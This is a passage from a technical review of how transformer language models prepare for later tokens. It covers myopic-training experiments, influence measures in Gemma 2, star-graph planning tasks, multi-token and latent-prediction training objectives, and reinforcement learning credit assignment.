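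The figures come from one training run, and to save computation Rofin and colleagues measured influence only for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The results were noisy and varied across stages of the game. Irrelevant squares lack a reliable direct signal almost by definition, so finding the other two signals above zero is more informative.

### Syntax and story position

To test natural language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on 64-token passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss over ten runs of each kind was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, although a higher loss is only indirect evidence about coherence.

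Probes for syntax (parts of speech and grammatical relations) did about equally well on myopic and ordinary models. In the ordinary models, the direct influence on these features was significantly larger than the pre-cached influence at every layer. We would expect this of local features, because a word's grammatical role constrains the next word.

The exception was a token's position in the original story. The training passages started at random points, so a model had to infer from the content whether a token was near the beginning or the end. In the second and third layers, pre-cached influence on this feature was larger than direct influence. It appeared partway through training, which Rofin and colleagues take as a hint that a circuit involving the feature was forming.

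This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that pre-caching helps create a representation of a lasting property of a text, but it covers only one such property in very small models. Nearby words may also reveal much of that property, since "once upon a time" usually marks a beginning and "happily ever after" an end.

### Why the two myopia gaps differ so much

The gap on TinyStories was 0.76 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.1. Wu and colleagues found a gap less than a sixth as large with GPT-2, 0.12 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.13. Model size cannot explain the difference, because the TinyStories models were much smaller than GPT-2, and the Pythia experiments found smaller gaps in smaller models. Passage length does not explain it either, because both studies used passages of 64 tokens.

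One likely reason is that the two papers describe cutting the gradient at different places. Attention multiplies each earlier hidden state by one matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. According to their appendix, Wu and colleagues cut the gradient before this multiplication, so the loss at a later position can't change the earlier hidden state but still trains both matrices. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after the multiplication. If their code follows that description, the matrices can learn only from each position's attention to itself.

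A model trained in this way would lack both pre-caching and well-trained attention. It could still learn to form queries, but not to turn earlier hidden states into keys that match those queries or into useful values. Even copying the previous word would become harder. The larger gap would then partly reflect poorly trained attention, and would overstate the importance of pre-caching.

This explanation is inferred from the two descriptions, since neither study compares both cuts on the same model and data. The models also differed in depth, training text and length of training, any of which could matter. For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues' smaller figure is probably the better estimate of what pre-caching itself contributes at this scale. The influence measurements don't have the same problem, because Rofin and colleagues took them from normally trained models.

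### Whether prediction and preparation compete

If one hidden state has to help predict both the next token and later ones, separating the two tasks might improve a model. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this by inserting an extra position after every token. The model reads the token at the original position, and all later positions can attend to the resulting hidden states. It predicts the next token at the extra position, whose hidden states are available only to the next 64 or so tokens. The model therefore has to prepare for more distant tokens at the original positions, while the extra positions can specialise in prediction.

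The extra positions also give the model more computation, so Monea and colleagues trained a control that has the same extra positions but uses them for both prediction and long-term storage. The table shows each model's loss on held-out text after training on 20 billion tokens of educational web text.

| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Extra positions, jobs combined | Extra positions, jobs separate |
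|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

Separating prediction from preparation gave the lowest loss at every size. Its advantage over the ordinary transformer grew from 0.042 to 0.068 nats, but its advantage over the control stayed between 0.019 and 0.021, so the growth seems to come from the extra computation. The results suggest that prediction and preparation do compete for capacity, but not that the competition gets worse as models grow. The loss this competition adds is close to the 0.02 nats that Wu and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 by a quite different method.

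Monea and colleagues also measured the gradient from later losses relative to the gradient from the immediate next token. At every distance up to 512 tokens, this ratio was higher for the storage stream than for an ordinary transformer's hidden states. They then limited the trained models to the most recent 64 stored states. This raised the loss more in the models with a storage stream than in the controls, so the stored states had evidently come to hold more useful information about distant text. All the models were trained with the same next-token loss and differed only in the route its gradient took.

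Most of these comparisons use a single training run per model. Monea and colleagues repeated a shorter version with three random seeds at 131 million parameters, and the advantage over both the ordinary model and the control was statistically significant.

### Immediate and later effects in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large model to measure influence is too expensive. Rofin and colleagues therefore derived an approximation that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature w at one position and measure how much each prediction changes, using the KL divergence between the original and new probabilities. The ratio

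Q(w) = (total change in predictions after the next token) / (change in the next-token prediction)

approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. If removing a feature changes the next-token prediction by 0.02 nats and each of the following nine predictions by 0.01, then Q = 0.09/0.02 = 4.5.

They applied this to Gemma 2 2B, using a sparse autoencoder for layer 15. For each feature, they selected varied passages that activated it strongly, set the feature to zero at the token where it was most active, and measured the effect over a window of ten tokens. After they dropped features with little effect on any prediction, 14,565 remained.

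Many features with very high or very low Q were related to code. The feature with the highest Q, about 13,711, was for class and method definitions, and the one with the lowest, 0.002, was for HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. A feature for the article "An" also had a low Q, 0.011, as one would expect if the feature mainly constrains the next word.

To test the pattern, Rofin and colleagues had a language model label features as formal if their descriptions concerned code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. The Q values of formal features varied more than those of other features. Their standard deviation on a logarithmic scale was 1.63, a factor of about 5.1, compared with 1.23, a factor of about 3.4, for the rest. Steering with high-Q features made the model write more code and punctuation than average, while steering with low-Q features had no clear effect of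 this kind.

Rofin and colleagues interpret the link as a sign that formal text requires more preparation, for example to track the nested structure of a program. That fits features for brackets or function definitions, which constrain tokens well beyond the next one. But a ratio also becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. Many tokens in code are almost certain from the immediate context, so removing a feature just before one of them can hardly change the next prediction. The most extreme values may reflect this more than any unusually large effect on later text.

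Q is also measured on the finished model, so a breadcrumb, a feature that formed to help with the next token, would have a high Q if later positions came to depend on it. Less importantly, the derivation assumes that the model predicts the data perfectly and that removing the feature is a small change. The ten-token window also leaves out effects further away, so a feature that matters a hundred tokens later might have a low Q.

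### Pre-cached features and look-ahead

Rofin and colleagues tested whether features with high Q are the ones that make later tokens readable from Gemma's hidden states. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from these states, then measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps use most. This alignment correlated negatively with Q at every distance, so features with mainly immediate effects tended to contribute more to look-ahead than those with mainly later effects.

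Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead. On this explanation, a hidden state can reveal a later token because the information that helps predict the next token also helps predict the ones after it. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the information that the location is New York City helps predict "New" as the next token and "York" as the one after it.

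The result is less surprising given what a pre-cached feature contains. In the sine task, the value stored at each position is used in a later calculation. Alone, it gives little information about the answer, which also depends on nine other sines and on the switch. Similarly, a feature for an open bracket in a program affects much of what follows but doesn't identify the fourth token ahead. Linear maps to specific tokens would tend to miss both kinds of feature.

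The test therefore counts against pre-caching as the main source of short-range look-ahead in Gemma 2 2B, but it does not rule out pre-caching for longer plans. The maps cover only a few tokens ahead, while a rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break. A direction can also align with such a map without affecting what the model writes. For a planned rhyme, the model might pre-cache the required sound and use it to predict a particular word only after generating the rest of the line.

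## What changes when the training objective looks further ahead

Next-token training rewards a model for preparing later words only indirectly, through gradients that flow from later losses back to earlier hidden states. Several newer objectives reward this preparation directly by training each position to predict tokens or hidden states further ahead. If they produce hidden states that ordinary training does not, the difference indicates what the next-token loss leaves out.

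### A path with one hard step

Nagarajan and Bachmann designed a task that has a simple solution but on which next-token training fails. Several paths of equal length lead away from a central node, and each node is labelled with a random number. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the central node and the end of one path. The model must write out the path between them.

Suppose the connections are 12→31, 5→8, 8→20 and 5→12, the centre is 5 and the goal is 20. The answer is the path 5, 8, 20. The only hard choice is the first step, from 5 to either 8 or 12. Working backwards from the goal makes this choice easy, since only 8 leads to 20 and only 5 leads to 8.

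Teacher forcing lets the model avoid this work on all the other steps. When it learns to predict the node after 8, the correct node, 8, is already in its input. Only one connection leads out of 8, so the model can find that connection in the list and copy the number that follows. This is much like the copying in the A B C example and requires no knowledge of the goal.

A model that has learned only to copy must guess the first step. With five paths of four steps each, guessing adds ln 5 = 1.61 nats of loss on that token, or 0.40 nats per token over the whole path. This is a large error, unlike the tiny average loss from forgetting the first symbol in the X/Y texts, but training provides little signal about how to reduce it. Choosing the right branch takes a chain of lookups from the goal back to the centre, and one wrong lookup makes the result no better than a guess. If the model had ten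 candidate operations for each of four lookups, it would have to search 10,000 combinations, and getting three of the four right would not lower the loss. Predicting the later nodes on the path could have trained the lookups one at a time, but the model already predicts those nodes perfectly by copying.

Nagarajan and Bachmann trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a recurrent-style Mamba model on 200,000 examples. The models fitted their training data, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as if they had picked a branch at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

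Two changes to the training confirmed the diagnosis. In the first, the model wrote the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, so every step was a lookup. Accuracy rose sharply, even for models without pretraining. In the second, the researchers replaced the true earlier nodes in the input with uninformative placeholders, which made copying impossible. Most models then could not fit even the training data, but those trained on some of the easier graphs learned the task and solved new examples. They became accurate on the later nodes first, as expected if they were working backwards.

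Nagarajan and Bachmann conjecture, but did not test, that fiction poses the same problem. A writer may choose a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but a model given both can predict the resolution without learning to plan the backstory and conflict.

Next-token training can work on some path-finding tasks. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained next-token models on less regular graphs, and the models found 92% of four-node paths and 60% of six-node paths. For the shorter paths, the hidden states before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which is also consistent with the models working backwards. Each graph had two correct routes, so a guessed first step was more likely to be correct than in a star graph.

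### Predicting several tokens at once

Placeholders remove the copying shortcut by hiding the true tokens, which is too drastic for ordinary text. A milder approach keeps those tokens in the input but asks each position for more than the next one. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, used the loss

Lₙ = − Σₜ Σᵢ log p(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ),

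where i runs from 1 to n. All n predictions use the same main network, and each distance has its own output head, a small extra network that developers can discard after training. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the second head must predict "Austin" from the hidden state at "Texas", without seeing "is". Ordinary training rewards having "Austin" there only through pre-caching or shared weights, whereas the multi-token loss rewards it at that very position.

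Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code to predict either the next token or several upcoming tokens, keeping the total number of parameters equal for both objectives. Predicting several tokens made the small models worse and the large ones better. The 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12% more problems than its next-token counterpart on the programming test HumanEval and 17% more on another, MBPP. Results on ordinary language were weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict two tokens matched the next-token model on multiple-choice tests, and one trained to predict four did slightly worse. On school mathematics problems, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion tokens of training but behind after 500 billion.

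One of their experiments tested a non-local ability. They trained small models on children's stories, then replaced the characters' names in test stories with random two-token names. When such a name reappears, the model can predict its second token only by copying it from earlier in the story. Next-token models with far fewer than 100 million parameters hardly learned to do this, while models of the same size trained to predict two tokens ahead did much better. The gap disappeared at about 100 million parameters, where the next-token loss alone was enough for models to learn the ability.

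Multi-token prediction has since become common. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it. Developers use it partly because it can speed up text generation. The extra heads draft several tokens, the ordinary head checks them all at once, and the model keeps those that pass. Developers may therefore use the method without expecting it to improve the hidden states.

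DeepSeek's version also requires a single hidden state to encode less about later tokens. As Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) explain in *LightMTP*, each extra module receives the true token just before the one it must predict. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the module that predicts "York" receives "New", while Gloeckle and colleagues' heads have to predict "York" without it.

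### What the extra gradient contains

Teoh split the gradient of the multi-token loss into two parts. Suppose an extra head gives the distribution p for a token several places ahead. The model will predict that token again in the ordinary way once it has read the tokens in between, and q is its distribution at that point. If x has a 1 for the token that actually occurs and 0 for all others, and W is the output matrix, the gradient at the head's hidden state is

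Wᵀ(p − x) = Wᵀ(p − q) + Wᵀ(q − x).

The first part pulls the early prediction towards the one the model will make later. The second depends on which token occurs. For example, suppose the head gives "Austin" a probability of 0.4 and the later prediction gives it 0.7. The entry for "Austin" in p − q is −0.3 whichever token occurs. Its entry in q − x is −0.3 if "Austin" occurs and +0.7 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.7, the q − x entry averages to 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so the second part adds only noise.

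In models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the second part made up about 80% of the multi-token gradient that reached the main network. Its signal-to-noise ratio was less than a quarter of the first part's, and the gap grew with model size. A small step along the first part lowered the ordinary next-token loss, while a step along the second raised it.

Teoh then removed the second part from the updates to the main network and the extra heads. At 1.2 billion parameters, next-token perplexity on educational web text was 10.57 with ordinary training, 10.89 with standard multi-token training and 10.74 with the corrected version. The correction cut the increase in loss over ordinary training from 0.030 to 0.016 nats per token. Average accuracy on a set of short tests was 56.75% with ordinary training, 56.80% with standard multi-token training and 57.31% with the corrected version.

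The change also appeared in the output matrix, which all the heads share. Teoh measured its effective rank, roughly the number of directions in the hidden state that it substantially uses. The rank was 496 after next-token training, 131 after standard multi-token training and 437 after the corrected version. Much of the harm from multi-token training may therefore come from noise and the shared output matrix, rather than from a conflict between predicting the next token and predicting later ones.

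The model itself produces the target for the useful part of the gradient. This target adds no information about the text that the ordinary predictions don't already contain, but it rewards the model for having that information several tokens earlier.

### Predicting hidden states instead of tokens

The next token can matter little to what comes later in a text. After "In the morning she", for example, many verbs could follow without changing the rest of the story, so a model learns little from guessing which one the author chose. Other training objectives therefore use summaries of the later text as targets.

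Hu and colleagues' belief state transformer uses two networks. One reads the text up to some point, and the other reads backward from the end of the text to a later point. Together they predict the token after the first stretch and the token before the second. To help predict the token before the second stretch, the first network's hidden state must contain information about much more than the next token. Teoh and colleagues say the method helps with planning tasks but note that the second transformer adds a lot of computation.

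Teoh and colleagues' own method, next-latent prediction, adds only a small network during training. It receives the final hidden state hₜ and the true next token, and predicts hₜ₊₁. A second term in the loss compares the token probabilities computed from the predicted state with those computed from the actual state. The small network can also take its own predictions as input to predict several steps ahead. Training treats the target state as fixed, because otherwise the model could make the task easier by making all its hidden states alike. With perfect training, the hidden state must be a belief state. They report more compact representations and better lookahead than with next-token training.

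Under this objective, the small network receives each token as it arrives, so the hidden state only needs enough information to be updated correctly, whichever token comes next. It does not need to indicate any particular future word.

Czinczoll and colleagues describe and test Mahajan and colleagues' future summaries, which come from a second language model that reads text from right to left. The second model's hidden state at a given point summarises everything that comes after, and the main model learns to predict that state. Training the second model roughly doubles the total compute needed for training.

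Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, add a slower level to next-latent prediction. An attention module combines the last k hidden states into a summary, and another network predicts what the summary will be k tokens later without seeing the tokens in between. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. To test how far ahead the learned states remain useful, they rolled the states forward by up to eight steps and measured how well the results predicted tokens. Errors were similar to those of next-latent prediction at short distances and lower at longer ones. On code, drafts for the eighth token ahead matched the model's later choice 34.0% of the time, compared with 23.4% for next-latent prediction. HumanEval scores were 8.8% for next-token training, 9.2% for multi-token training, 10.6% for next-latent prediction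 and 11.3% for the new method. These measurements show that the states support longer forecasts, but they do not identify which properties of the text the states contain.

LightMTP, by Czinczoll and colleagues, also uses the model's own hidden states as targets. A small network takes the final hidden state at one position and predicts a middle layer's hidden states at later positions. One version predicts only the state k tokens ahead, and the other predicts the states for all of the next k tokens.

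| Objective | What each position predicts | Receives the true tokens in between? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token, separate heads | The next n tokens | No |
| Multi-token, DeepSeek's design | Several upcoming tokens | Yes |
| Next-latent prediction | The next hidden state | Yes |
| Future summaries | A right-to-left model's state | No |
| Hierarchical latent prediction | The next hidden state and a later summary | Yes for the state, no for the summary |
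| LightMTP | Middle-layer states up to k tokens ahead | No |

### What anticipation costs

Czinczoll and colleagues compared most of these objectives in one experiment. They trained 24-layer models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters on about 9 to 11 billion tokens of educational web text. They ran next-token training with five random seeds and every other method with three. The multi-token methods with larger heads used up to 21% more training text.

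Linear probes were trained on the final layer's hidden states to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead. All the alternatives to next-token training made tokens beyond the next one easier to predict, but they often made the next token itself harder to predict. Simple linear heads in the style of Gloeckle and colleagues gave the largest improvement at two to five tokens ahead. From 12 tokens on, however, probes on the same model did worse than probes on the model trained for next-token prediction. Training the model to predict a few tokens ahead had evidently not made its hidden states more informative about text much further on.

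The researchers summarise the trade-off as

anticipation cost = (increase in next-token loss) / (gain in accuracy on later tokens),

measuring the loss in bits per byte of text. A method that added 0.02 bits and made later tokens 4 percentage points more predictable would cost 0.005 bits per point. The four lowest costs all belonged to versions of LightMTP. Future summaries and the DeepSeek-style method cost about a hundred times as much as the best of them.

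That factor exaggerates the practical difference. The best versions of LightMTP had almost the same next-token loss as ordinary training, so the numerator is close to zero and small random differences can change the ratio greatly. The underlying scores in the table are more informative. They cover objectives that look four tokens ahead, plus future summaries, which have no fixed horizon. CORE is the average over 22 language tasks, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when that word depends on earlier sentences. Countdown is a planning task for which Czinczoll and colleagues trained separate models.

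| Objective | Perplexity per byte | LAMBADA | CORE | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 1.683 | 43.6% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| Multi-token, transformer heads | 1.712 | 42.1% | 39.3% | 51.4% |
| Multi-token, linear heads | 1.698 | 42.8% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| Multi-token, DeepSeek-style | 1.762 | 35.7% | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| Future summaries | 1.685 | 44.4% | 40.3% | 34.9% |
| LightMTP, all four states | 1.683 | 43.2% | 40.3% | 54.0% |
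| LightMTP, fourth state only | 1.684 | 43.3% | 40.1% | 55.5% |

All three token-level methods did worse than next-token training on general language. LightMTP avoided nearly all of this decline but did not clearly improve on next-token training, since the differences on LAMBADA and CORE are within the variation between runs.

The poor result for the DeepSeek-style method is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own models. Czinczoll and colleagues tested the method with three extra modules at full weight in the loss, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used one module with a weight that fell from 0.3 to 0.1. Teoh also used three modules at full weight but trained for longer, and found much less damage.

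### Countdown and other planning tasks

In Countdown, a model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 48, it can compute 3 × 4 = 12, 6 − 2 = 4 and 12 × 4 = 48. Starting with 2 + 3 = 5 is also correct arithmetic, but it leaves 4, 5 and 6, which cannot make 48. As in the star graph, whether an early choice is right depends on what comes later.

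Czinczoll and colleagues trained on 500,000 problems and tested the models on targets that had not appeared in training. Models trained on next-token prediction solved 46.4% of the test problems. The multi-token and LightMTP models solved between 47.8% and 58.9%, and all but one solved at least 50%. Linear heads that looked eight tokens ahead reached the top score of 58.9%, and the best LightMTP model reached 56.7%. The head sizes that the researchers report for this task match their 12-layer models, so these scores seem to come from networks with far fewer than 1.5 billion parameters.

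They also checked whether the target was still reachable after each equation. Starting with the first equation, the multi-token and LightMTP models left it reachable more often than the next-token model did, so the improvement came at least partly from better early choices, not only from fewer arithmetic errors.

The three runs with future summaries ended at 39.2%, 17.7% and 47.7% accuracy, and in two of them accuracy became unstable late in training. Czinczoll and colleagues had replaced the method's transformer block with a smaller network and used a different loss, so the result is weak evidence against the original version.

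It is less clear how far ahead the model must look to get these gains. LightMTP reached about 50% even with a horizon of one token, where the model predicts only its own hidden state at the next position, though that state already contains information about the token after it. Longer horizons added another 6 points. An equation takes at least five tokens, so a horizon of eight tokens reaches from one equation into the next.

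Extra computation can also improve planning. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) fed a two-layer transformer's hidden states back into its input before it answered, and trained each of these states to predict a later token. This raised accuracy on 9×9 Sudoku from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding the same number of placeholder tokens without this training gave no improvement. On 4×4 puzzles, the new method reached 93.5%, compared with 80% for an ordinary transformer with 32 layers.

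Noci and colleagues converted the intermediate states into probabilities for the four digits of the small puzzles. Some states put most of the probability on one digit, while others divided it between several. The first prediction became more certain as the model added states for later cells. The method let the model keep several digits as candidates while it worked out their consequences. When the researchers added the method to pretrained language models, however, results on mathematics and logic were mixed and roughly matched those of ordinary training.

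### More readable tokens or more abstract states

A higher planning score could come from an abstract representation, such as which numbers in Countdown can still reach the target, or from having particular upcoming tokens available earlier. The probes in the LightMTP experiment test only for tokens, so they cannot distinguish these explanations.

Some of the information about later tokens may already have been in the model. Pal and colleagues found that later tokens were easiest to recover from GPT-J's middle layers, while Czinczoll and colleagues probed the final layer, which the extra objectives train directly. Those objectives could raise the probe's accuracy by carrying existing information through to that layer. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) supports this possibility. It starts from the observation that ordinary next-token models already contain a large amount of information about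 later tokens, and finds that light additions can extract more of it without harming normal generation.

In the LightMTP experiment, an extra term that encouraged different positions to have different hidden states made later tokens easier to read from those states, but it worsened perplexity on both web text and LAMBADA. In the programming test, the alternative objectives produced a smaller share of structural errors, such as using a module without importing it, than next-token training did. Czinczoll and colleagues conclude that these objectives improve local coherence but not necessarily understanding of the task.

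In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for representations more abstract than tokens by training transformers to navigate graphs and comparing hidden states from different routes. On random graphs, when two routes had reached the same position and had the same goal, the average cosine similarity between their hidden states was 0.29 after next-token training and 0.44 after four-token training. With four-token training, the hidden states depended more on the current position and goal and less on the route taken, as a belief state should.

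But the same pressure can merge situations that should stay separate. Zhong and colleagues show this with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. A next-token model learns that C follows A. A two-token model also learns that E comes two steps after A. Since both C and D lead to E, learning to predict E from A also strengthens the link from A to D, although that step never occurs. A model trained to predict later tokens may therefore come to favour an impossible route to them.

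In the trained transformers, this effect was small but consistent. On the random graph, the total probability of legal next steps fell from 99.5% with next-token training to 98.5% with four-token training. If a model sampled 20 steps independently at these rates, the chance that all were legal would fall from about 90% to 74%. The probability of particular illegal shortcuts towards a shared later token rose roughly fourfold, from 0.0027% to 0.0104%.

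Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison on Vafa and colleagues' dataset of shortest routes through Manhattan. The last two columns of the table show results from Vafa and colleagues' tests of whether a model distinguishes situations with different legal continuations.

| Training | Current intersection, by probe | Similarity of equivalent states | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
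|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 92.6% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Four-token | 96.4% | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Eight-token | 96.4% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The hidden states encoded the current position more clearly and were more alike when the situation was the same, but the models' predictions became worse at distinguishing different situations. Researchers using only the probe would have reported an improvement. With occasional forced detours, the share of routes that still reached the goal rose slightly, from 69% to 72% with eight-token training, so merging different situations did not make the models less robust to detours.

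Adding a loss that ties each long-range prediction to the hidden state the model later reaches reduced the problem. With a horizon of four, distinction precision recovered from 0.30 to 0.33, still below the score from next-token training. With a horizon of eight, it did not recover at all. Information about the true intermediate steps seems to help, but it does not guarantee that the model keeps every necessary distinction.

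How far ahead a model looks may depend less on the training objective than on the task. Using their measure of shared information, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that next-token and multi-token models looked ahead over similar distances. On artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's hidden states shared with later decisions fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. Multi-token training slowed this decline only slightly. On six-node paths, multi-token training raised accuracy from 60% to 85% and left more information about a correct route that the model did not choose. It brought no clear benefit on four-node paths, which next-token training already handled well.

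These comparisons are better evidence that multi-token training reorganises hidden states than that it adds a new kind of content to them. Multi-token training groups situations by the tokens that follow over the next few steps, while next-token training groups them more by the immediate next token. Situations grouped together by either criterion can still have different continuations later. Interventions could show whether the models use the regrouped states to plan, but these experiments used only probes, similarity measures and task scores.

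### Reinforcement learning

All the objectives above still learn from fixed text, which continues in the same way whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and receives a reward R for the result. A standard method changes the weights in the direction

E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) ],

averaged over answers that the model wrote. An early token thus gets credit for a success that comes much later. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may press models harder to plan, and this way of assigning credit makes the suggestion plausible.

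Rewarding a model for a correct early choice does not by itself teach it how to make that choice. Suppose a model can copy its way along any branch of a star graph and picks the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a single number. If the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is p. As z increases, the expected reward rises at the rate p(1 − p), while the log-probability of the right branch rises at the rate 1 − p. For p = 0.2, these rates are 0.16 and 0.8, so both objectives favor increasing z, but the reward gives a weaker signal. The model still has to find the whole chain of lookups before its guesses improve.

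Reinforcement learning could help more if the model is allowed to write intermediate steps. It could then list the path backwards from the goal, which the reversed-path experiment showed to be easy, and copy it out in the right order. Training would reward this strategy without requiring the plan to fit into a hidden state. After reinforcement learning, the model may therefore plan better in its written reasoning, while the hidden states before that reasoning encode no more about later tokens than they used to.

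Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models on rhymes and articles gave mixed results. They are only indirect evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because instruction tuning often combines it with training on example answers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues leave models trained with reinforcement learning to future work. A direct test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning by patching the hidden states that precede a planned word, with written reasoning turned off.
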